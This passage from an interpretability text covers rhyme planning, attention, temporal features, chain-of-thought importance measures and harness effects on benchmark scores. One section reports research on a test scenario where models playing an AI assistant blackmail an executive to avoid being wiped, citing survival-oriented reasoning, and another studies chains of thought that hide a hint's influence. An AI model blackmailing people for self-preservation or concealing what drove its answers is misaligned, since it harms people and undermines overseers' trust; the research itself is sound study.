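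The circuits' faithfulness also depends on how finely the schema divides the text. For the year task, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote some of the schemas, put all four digits of the starting year into one stretch. When the researchers also told Claude which tokens most affected the studied model's output, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human-written schema did. The coarser schema gave less faithful circuits than the finer one at small sizes but more faithful ones at larger sizes. The method requires the stretches to come in the same order in every prompt.

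### Where a model settles on a rhyme

Starting the analysis at too late a token position can make it impossible to tell two explanations apart. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written most of the line before choosing a final word that fit and rhymed, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to lead up to it.

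Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's feed-forward blocks. Its 30 million units are called features. Most are inactive on any given input, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output.

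The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break between the poem's two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, had activated features for the rhyming sound, which then activated those for the two words. To test whether the "rabbit" and "habit" features affected the final word, the researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green", one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

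The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the model's choice of "like", and suppressing them led the model to choose a transition that suited "habit". When the researchers let the model rewrite the whole line after an intervention, it often changed the sentence to lead up to the new word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the new word 70 per cent of the time.

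The model generated the second line, but running the finished text through the network once gives the same activations apart from rounding, so the line break can count as an earlier position in a single pass. A window that starts at "starving", the last word before "rabbit", would include features that promote "rabbit" and the attention that brings in information from the line break. It would leave out the point at which the candidates first appeared, so planning and improvisation would look much the same. It would also miss the effect on "like". The results don't show that Haiku always plans its rhymes, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The model may sometimes improvise, or their transcoder may have missed some features.

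### Rhyme planning in other models

Attempts to replicate this finding in open models show how easily one token position can be mistaken for another. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported that the finding replicated in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Haiku, adding features for a different rhyme worked at only one position. In one Gemma example, it raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. But that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, not the line break. A correction in July 2026 withdrew the claim to have found the same site, because later experiments showed that the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

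An intervention at the last token has the most direct route to the output, so it might work even if the model chooses the rhyme elsewhere. Jacopin tested this in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) by adding random features. These also had their greatest effect at the last token in most trials, although in the two models where steering worked well, the effect was far smaller than that of the rhyme features. A spike in effect at a position next to the output is therefore weak evidence that the decision happens there.

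Jacopin also let four small models write the whole final line after an intervention at the line break. In one set of 720 lines, the added word became the first word of the line 703 times, but the rhyme at the end didn't change. The features may have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin had chosen them for the words they promote and not by tracing them back from a completed poem. A last experiment avoided this problem by replacing the model's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with its state from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Jacopin doesn't take this to refute the result in Haiku, a much larger model.

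Larger models differ from one another too. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on models from three families and could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each. But when they patched in activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B clearly switched to the new rhyme. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept relying on the last word of the first line. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three models planned the rhyme at the line break.

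In Gemma-3-27B, the token position that matters also depends on the layer. In early layers, patching the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not. Around layer 30 this reverses, and the effect of patching the line break peaks at layer 33, where 63 per cent of the new lines had the other rhyme. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five heads in layers 28 and 30. The claim that the model plans at the line break is therefore true only of the later layers. The 63 per cent estimate is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts; its 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent.

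*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two mid-sized models. Researchers could steer the rhyme at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, so an analyst can't simply copy the window for this behaviour from one model to another.

The end of the window matters as well as the beginning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a model as planning a word only if an internal representation causes it to produce that word later and also shapes the words leading up to it. The simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", after which the model should say "an" if it is going to say "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" are active before the article, and switching such features off makes "an" less likely. A window that ends with the article is enough to test the effect on "an", but testing whether the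 model goes on to write "accountant" requires more than one forward pass. The paper also found that when writing couplets, Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned far ahead.

### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Even a window that covers every token can leave out part of the mechanism if the method holds that part fixed. Attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* keep the attention patterns from the original run fixed. This makes the contributions between features simple to calculate, but the graph can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. In the Aunt Sally example, the original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output but didn't show how the model had found that token.

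Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged the problem in another example, where the model completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The features for "opposite" seemed to work by changing where heads attended, an interaction they called "invisible to our current approach". Hanna and Ameisen's circuits have the same limitation, and also hold fixed how much the normalisation steps rescale each vector.

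Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to include these choices. A head's attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key, and each of these depends on the features active at its token. The researchers can therefore divide the score into contributions from pairs of features:

attention score = sum over all pairs of (strength of query feature × strength of key feature × how well the head matches the pair)

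If a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 3 and the head's match for them is 0.5, that pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. The full score is the sum over all such pairs, plus terms for bias and for whatever the features fail to capture.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each connection. If two features are several layers apart, information can pass between them through many combinations of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, three layers allow 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 routes, before counting the different tokens along the way. The researchers therefore identified features after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and each head's share can be calculated directly. With these smaller steps, however, the contributions that pass through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and may hold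 only for the prompt under study.

In some cases, the answer depended on the attention pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph led back to fairly similar features at the word "banana", which didn't explain why the answers differed. The two cases differed in which heads carried the information. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". A graph with fixed attention would have shown the information these heads moved without showing the comparison that determined the answer.

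The extension doesn't fully explain attention either. A head divides its attention among all the tokens it can see, so a token with a score of 3 may get most of it or very little, depending on the other scores. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores but have no automatic way to pick out the competing tokens that matter. In the Aunt Sally example, they also left out the effect of word order, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem differently, by splitting the space in which queries and keys meet into a few interpretable parts.

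An explanation that holds attention fixed can still be correct, but it covers only how information reached the output given where the heads attended. The researcher should state this limit, because a reader would otherwise assume that the graph covers everything between the prompt and the answer.

### Features that last longer than a token

The methods for finding features make their own assumptions about time. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that standard sparse autoencoders treat tokens as independent. During training, the autoencoder tries to minimise

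sum over tokens of (reconstruction error at that token + penalty for using many features at that token)

No term in this sum connects one token to the next. It assumes that the probability of a sequence of features is the product of the probabilities at each token, and that the number of features needed stays about the same throughout the text. Attention carries information from earlier tokens into the activations, but training does not reward the autoencoder for describing neighbouring tokens consistently.

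Language model activations don't fit these assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that they become more complex as a text goes on, and that up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation could be accounted for by the previous 500 tokens. They therefore propose temporal feature analysis, which splits each activation in two:

activation = predictable part + novel part

An attention step uses earlier tokens to estimate the predictable part of each activation. A standard sparse autoencoder then describes the remaining, novel part, so the method assumes independence only for that part. It reconstructed activations from Gemma-2-2B about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders did.

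The predictable and novel parts change at different speeds. Lubana and colleagues separated slow from fast changes in the activations and compared each with the features, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 for slow changes and 0.18 for fast ones, while the novel part scored 0.19 for slow changes and 0.75 for fast ones. Standard sparse autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 for slow changes and 0.54 for fast ones, so they mostly followed what was new at each token.

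This affects what the features can reveal about longer stretches of text. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike if the tokens came from the same event, while standard features showed little of this pattern. The predictable part also did better on sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Grouping the words by their standard features suggested the misleading reading, in which "the old man" is a person, while the predictable part linked the words in line with the correct reading.

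Most of these results show that the predictable part resembles the structure of the text, not that the model uses it. The closest to a causal test used a made-up map of nine connected words. After seeing a long random walk through the map, the model could predict which words might come next. The researchers then replaced the predictable part for the current word with that of another word, to see whether the predictions would shift to that word's neighbours. No other set of features allowed such edits, but this one worked for only four of the nine words, which is modest support for a claim about mechanism.

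Standard sparse autoencoders treat tokens as independent, which makes longer-lasting structure harder to see, but they can still find some features that carry information forward. *What's the plan?* describes one in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is usually also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when the model no longer needs a rhyme.

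The best time grain may also change with depth. Temporal feature analysis worked well in layers about halfway through the models. In a layer about four-fifths of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated, perhaps because later layers discard context that isn't useful for predicting the next token. If so, standard sparse autoencoders may suit the late layers, where the model selects the next token, better than the middle layers, where it represents the wider context.

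## Choosing a window across generated text

As with the rhyming couplets, a researcher can study a finished piece of reasoning in one forward pass. If the researcher intervenes, that pass can show how the change spreads through attention, but not how it would affect the text the model goes on to write. Suppose a model has written "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", and the researcher changes an activation at the first "340". In a pass over the finished text, the second "340" is part of the input, so it stays the same whatever the intervention does. If the model were still generating the text, it might write a different number there and use it to reach a different sum.

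To cover both, the temporal window has to run across many forward passes, and the candidate system has to include the sampler and the transcript. The generated text is usually a chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write very long chains of thought.

### What written steps add in computing power

A result computed in the last layer of a forward pass can't be used by any other layer in that pass. Once the sampler turns that result into a token, the next pass takes the token as input at the first layer and can build on it. Generating text therefore lets a model take more sequential steps than it has layers.

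*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, identifies depth, or the number of layers, as the main limit on what a model can work out without writing out intermediate steps. It credits William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) with the theoretical argument that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems that need more sequential steps as the input grows. One example is determining whether a path connects two points in a large network, though this impossibility result depends on a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory. The survey's other example, determining whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is doubtful because shallow circuits can do this if their gates count how many inputs are on, and the known limits on fixed-depth transformers don't rule out anything such circuits can do.

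*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) adds a comparison with latent thought, in which a model feeds its internal vectors back in without turning them into words. Summing eight numbers in pairs takes four additions, then two, then one, which makes seven additions on three levels. A model that writes can do one addition per step, so it needs about seven steps. A latent model with enough room in its vectors can do a whole level at once, so it needs about three rounds. In general, the number of written steps grows with the size of the computation, and the number of latent rounds grows with its depth. The sampler's random draws give written reasoning a different advantage. They let a model estimate how many solutions a problem has, such as the number of ways to colour a graph, in some cases where a latent model without randomness can't.

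In this theory, very short chains add little. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model has the same upper limit on what it can compute as one that answers at once. All these results concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and Xu and Sato even allow a different model for each input length. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model uses its written steps in this way.

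### Sentences as steps

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single forward pass is too fine a unit for a model that takes its own output as input. The chains of thought in the study averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, which makes almost nine million pairs of tokens that might depend on each other, but only about ten thousand pairs of sentences. Sentences are also more coherent than tokens and often match a reasoning step, while a paragraph is more likely to mix several.

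They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model, and ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, 20 in all. They ignored everything after the point where more than 98 per cent of fresh continuations gave the same answer. This is a practical rule for deciding where to end the window.

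They measure a sentence's importance mainly by resampling. They cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then do the same from the end of the sentence. From the first set, they keep only the runs whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. They then compare the distributions of final answers in the two sets using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

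The other two measures are based on attention inside the network. One records how much attention each sentence receives from later ones. Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences far back in the text. The other measure blocks all attention to a sentence and records how much the token probabilities change in each later sentence. Because the text stays fixed, this captures direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

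On the resampling measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more than sentences that calculate, although calculation was the most common type. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, gave the opposite ranking. One problem, which was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, giving 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. At sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point misses the change because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

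The three measures agree only loosely. Resampling and blocked attention correlated at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Resampling and receiver-head attention correlated at 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement with blocked attention substantial, because the two measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. Still, with correlations this low, a sentence that ranks near the top on one measure may rank much lower on another, so anyone claiming that a sentence is important should say which measure they used.

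The evidence that receiver heads matter is also modest. Ablating 512 receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, reduced accuracy from 64 per cent to 28 per cent, while ablating 512 other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37 per cent. With 256 heads ablated, the difference between the two groups was only 4 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

### Why a single run is not enough

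A model that samples its words can write many different chains of thought for one prompt. If one of them contains a doubt and then a correct answer, nobody can tell from that text alone whether the doubt helped. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that causal claims about reasoning require comparing many continuations from the same point. The prompt and the text so far fix the network's state, so the continuations differ only because of random sampling, which makes resampling similar to a randomised experiment.

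It also avoids a problem with the usual way of testing written reasoning, which is to insert a sentence by hand. In scenarios where models threatened to expose someone's secrets, Macar and colleagues tested sentences that might discourage this, such as doubts or ethical worries. They compared handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other texts with sentences the model itself produced at that point. Handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had effects close to zero, while the model's own had larger effects, and some removed the behaviour completely. In the blackmail scenario, the text that followed showed no sign of a handwritten sentence 24.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for the model's own. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the text doesn't matter.

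### When a removed idea comes back

If a sentence is removed from a model's text, the model may write the same idea again a little later. To measure this, Macar and colleagues remove the sentence and everything after it, let the model continue, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they repeat the process from that sentence. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds in which it returns. An idea that returns in the first two continuations but not in the third scores 2.

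They calculate a second version of importance by comparing runs that contain the sentence with runs where its content never appears. Invented figures show how much the two versions can differ. Suppose that 80 of 100 continuations reach answer X when a sentence is present. After the researcher replaces it with a sentence that means something else, 75 of 100 reach X, but the original idea returns later in 90 of the 100 runs. Of the 10 runs where it never returns, 3 reach X.

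| Runs | Share reaching X | Question it answers, compared with the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence present | 80% | None (this is the point of comparison) |
| Sentence replaced, all 100 runs | 75% | Did it matter that the model wrote this sentence at this point? |
| Sentence replaced and the idea never returns, 10 runs | 30% | Does the answer depend on the idea appearing somewhere in the text? |

Deleting the sentence barely changed how often the model reached X, but losing the idea changed it a lot. The KL divergences are about 0.007 and 0.58 respectively. The other 90 runs fit this reading, since 72 of them reached X, again 80 per cent. An engineer who wants to know what deleting the sentence would do needs the 75 per cent figure, while a researcher explaining how the model reaches X needs the 30 per cent figure.

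A gap of 5 points between two sets of 100 runs could easily be chance, and 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. The ten runs may also be unusual in other ways. For example, a mistake early in the continuation could have both kept the model from returning to the idea and led it to the wrong answer. Cutting the text each time the idea returns lets the researcher use the other 90 runs as well, but it still keeps only continuations in which the idea stays away.

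### What self-preservation sentences do

Macar and colleagues applied these methods to a well-known 2025 test in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads in the company's emails that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive, and their reasoning often includes statements such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader might naturally conclude that a drive for self-preservation causes the blackmail.

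The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. In all four models, self-preservation sentences were the least resilient type and disappeared after about one to four rounds of replacement. Fully removing their content changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a value of 0.002 corresponds to a fall in one outcome's probability from 80 per cent to about 77.5 per cent. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. This difference appeared only when the researchers removed the ideas completely; a single replacement made all types look about equally important.

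Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation influences the models. That caution is justified because the experiment removes a statement from the chain of thought but leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt. The network could still represent the threat and act on it without writing anything about survival. Testing that would require changing the prompt or the activations. They also describe the sentences as rationalisations after the fact, but the data don't establish this. The sentences may equally restate something that had already influenced the plan.

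### Component or by-product

Written reasoning is a component of the mechanism if later forward passes use it to reach the answer, and a by-product if the network reaches the answer another way. In both cases, changing the question changes the text, so the text meets the top-down half of the mutual manipulability test. Distinguishing the two cases requires changing the text itself and checking whether the answer changes.

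In the multiplication example, the researcher could change "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 78" and let the model continue. If it ends with 418, it used the written partial product in the sum. If it writes "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68", it has read the text and corrected it, so an unchanged final answer doesn't show that the text is a by-product. If it gives 408 without comment, the network probably obtained the product in some other way, though it may have done so only because it detected the error in the text.

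Reasoning can also be a component even when it omits something that influenced it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain of thought into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to go back and check; the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

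This shows that the text can carry the hint's influence by itself. The reverse experiment, which places text written without the hint into a prompt that contains the hint, would measure how much influence the hint also has directly.

In other cases the answer hardly depends on any particular step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step by its advantage:

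advantage = share of continuations reaching the original answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

They call a step consequential if it very probably changes this share by more than 10 percentage points. They asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to judge 100 stories whose authors most people thought were in the wrong. Without a cue, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15 per cent when a cue suggested that the author was not in the wrong. In the cued example they show, almost every continuation reached the same verdict from the start.

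The flat line doesn't show that the cue had turned the reasoning into a by-product, because each continuation still includes its own reasoning. A model that needs to write out its steps and always writes suitable ones would give the same line. Du and colleagues describe such a case, in which a strong model may evaluate a logical expression correctly from any point in its working, so a step has zero advantage even though the answer depends on it. The same objection applies to their claim that larger models and reasoning models do better mainly because they have effectively solved more problems before they start to write. Their figures show that success is likely from the start, but that success may still depend on what the model writes.

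### What a reader can tell from the text

Du and colleagues tested whether readers can see which steps in a chain of thought mattered, as people usually assume they can. The readers were language models, so the results don't show how well people would do. One response contained two similar sentences in which the model wondered whether it had made a mistake. The earlier one didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the later one, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

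About 2 per cent of all steps in the main test were consequential. The researchers scored each reader on how many of these steps it found and how many of its choices were right, then compared the scores with the highest score possible given the measurement noise. The best untrained reader scored a ninth of that maximum. Readers trained for the task reached about half the maximum on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 per cent of it on correct ones. The decisive step in a wrong response is often the sentence that announces the answer, and this easy pattern may explain part of the difference.

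Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the same kind of information inside the network. They define importance differently, counting a step as important if the model can no longer answer correctly when asked to answer immediately without it. To find the important steps, they removed as many steps as possible in an order based on the model's internal signals. They then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80 per cent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same text, was right at most 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

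This comparison favours the probes because they were trained for the task and Gemini was not, and because the labels came from a method that used the model's internal signals. Nikankin and colleagues addressed the first problem by also training a text classifier, which did better than Gemini but worse than the probes. To control for the second, they repeated the test with other labels. Their method of ranking steps was only slightly better than a random order. For one model, it reduced the text to 23 per cent of its steps, compared with 26 per cent for a random order and 32 per cent for Gemini's ranking. The random order did better in one of the ten comparisons.

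Probes can't support the title's claim that models "know" what is important, since the model may not use the information. Much of the information can also be recovered from the text with a suitable model. When the researchers passed one model's reasoning through a different model, probes on the second model's activations predicted the labels about as well as probes on the first model's. However, a language model asked to judge the steps in words mostly fails to recover the information.

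### Filler tokens

Meaningless text can also matter to the computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, the models could solve problems that they failed when they had to answer immediately. They needed special training to learn to use the dots.

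Each dot gives the network another position to compute at, and the heads at the answer can attend to all these positions. This adds room for parallel work but not depth, because the same dot enters the first layer whatever the previous pass computed. A written "68" does add depth, because it carries a result back to the first layer. In the models with dots, the computation at those positions is a component, but a reader cannot learn anything about it from the dots themselves.

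A readable chain of thought could partly work in the same way. If accuracy drops when a passage is deleted, that doesn't show that its words mattered, because the deletion also removes its token positions. Replacing the passage with unrelated text of the same length is a better control, although the unfamiliar text may cause problems of its own.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Latent reasoning removes the words. In a method called Coconut, the model's last vector at one position becomes the input at the next. Because the vector isn't reduced to a single word, it could in principle represent several possible next steps at once. Nobody can read these vectors, or "thoughts", to check whether the model uses them as a scratchpad, as researchers often say it does.

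Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested the idea on chess. He trained a language model, Qwen3-14B, to explain a position in five written sections and then choose a move. He next replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward legal moves of good quality. Before and after that last stage, he changed what filled the four positions and counted legal moves on the same 100 boards:

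| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed average of thoughts from other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| The embedding of a padding token | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Random vectors, which hold no information about the board, did no harm, but a researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that the thoughts were essential. Zeros seem to fail because the model never otherwise receives such an input, and zero ablation within a single forward pass carries the same risk. After reinforcement learning, removing the positions hurt performance slightly, and this effect became statistically significant when Kshirsagar repeated the test on that version with 1,000 boards. The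 average and random vectors still made no detectable difference.

Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly helped by shaping the weights during training. If so, the thoughts helped cause the ability but are not components of its mechanism. The experiment is better evidence that the thoughts are not components than that they shaped the weights, because it shows that the model ignores their content but not that training with them improved the weights.

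The negative result is also limited to one model and one measure. The share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice stayed at 9 to 10 per cent throughout training, which Kshirsagar says is close to what random legal moves would score, so the model had no skill at choosing good moves for the thoughts to support. The model still wrote the other three sections in words before it moved, and it could have used them to work out whatever the thoughts would otherwise have supplied, much as backup heads take over from ablated name movers. A stronger test would use a model that reasons only in vectors, on a task it fails without them.

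## Dividing credit among the model, its training, its memory and its harness

Crediting the latent thoughts in Kshirsagar's chess experiment with the model's legal moves would mean crediting the wrong part of the system. People make similar mistakes about harnesses. Sometimes they credit a model with something its harness or training procedure did, as when a chatbot multiplies correctly by using a calculator and its network gets the credit. Other times they remove a support the model needs and, when it fails, conclude that it never had the capacity. A benchmark of puzzle games has recently prompted arguments about both mistakes.

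### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the model a best score of 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

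The harnesses differ in what they keep between moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When a conversation gets long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow a comparison at the same level:

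| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run. On games solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

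Some well-known claims about Astra are true only when it runs in one particular harness. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, but it measured this in the Provider Adapter, which preserves Astra's reasoning from one move to the next. That may well be the fairer comparison with people, who also remember their train of thought between moves, but the claim applies only to Astra with its reasoning preserved.

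### How ARC Prize and OpenAI read the gap

Before Astra came out, OpenAI had made its case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each turn Sol had to work out the game again from a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the number of tokens it wrote to about a sixth.

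OpenAI concludes that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and ran this comparison itself, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra found an even larger gap between harnesses.

If OpenAI is right, ARC Prize earlier gave models less credit than they deserved. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game and listed how the models failed. In such a record, a model looks like a poor planner if its harness keeps deleting its plan.

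ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. By September it was using the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The leaderboard now reports scores from both. OpenAI says on its launch page that Astra saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person.

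These positions are compatible as long as each score is attributed only to the system that produced it. A low score in the Standard harness is good evidence that a model can't play these games from its own notes, but much weaker evidence that it can't learn them at all.

Press reports soon compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 without accounting for the different harnesses, and The Next Web admits that it printed this comparison too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7. The 92-point gap between the headline figures therefore falls to 55 points when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 points come from moving Astra to a different one.

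ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's model a verified score of 30.16 per cent. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that the same model completed every level and scored 99.95 per cent in its harness, but ARC Prize has not verified this. If the developers used the public games, they could have adjusted the harness until it worked on them, in which case the two scores aren't comparable. If the claim is correct, however, the benchmark can no longer distinguish an older model from Astra when each has a harness that suits it.

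### The best score over many systems

Because developers choose prompts and sampling methods that work well, a model's published score is approximately a maximum:

reported score of a model ≈ highest score among the systems built on that model

This is why success and failure differ as evidence about a model. A good score shows that at least one system built on the model can do the task, but a bad score shows only that the tested system did poorly, and another might do better.

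But a model's maximum score depends on which systems are allowed to count. With no restriction, every model's maximum would be 100 per cent, because somebody could build a harness that contains the answers. Maths benchmarks often rule out calculators for a similar reason. Astra's highest score is 62.7 per cent if only the Standard harness counts and 99.9 per cent if the Provider Adapter counts as well. ARC Prize and OpenAI agree on what happened in each run, and disagree mainly about which systems a score for "the model" should cover.

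### Crossing two models with two harnesses

A swap test separates the contributions of model and harness by running two models in each of two harnesses. Here are some invented scores:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 30 |
| Strong model | 40 | 90 |

Going from the weak model in the plain harness to the strong model in the rich one raises the score by 70 points. Changing only the model adds 20 and changing only the harness adds 10. The remaining 40 appear only when both change:

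combination = 90 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 40

Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means that the question "how much did the harness add?" has several correct answers. A team that upgrades the model first will gain 20 points from the model and then 50 from the harness. A team that upgrades the harness first will gain 10 points from the harness and then 60 from the model. Removing the strong model from the best system lowers the score by 60 points, and removing the rich harness instead lowers it by 50. Those losses add up to 110 points, although there are only 70 to explain. Splitting the 40-point interaction equally credits the model with 40 points in total and the harness with 30, but this split is a convention and adds no information about the system.

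ARC Prize's figures fit a similar table, with reasoning effort in place of the model. The score rises 63.4 points, from 35.2 with no effort in the Standard harness to 98.6 with maximum effort in the Provider Adapter. Effort alone adds 27.5 points and the harness alone adds 61.5, so the interaction between them is −25.6 points.

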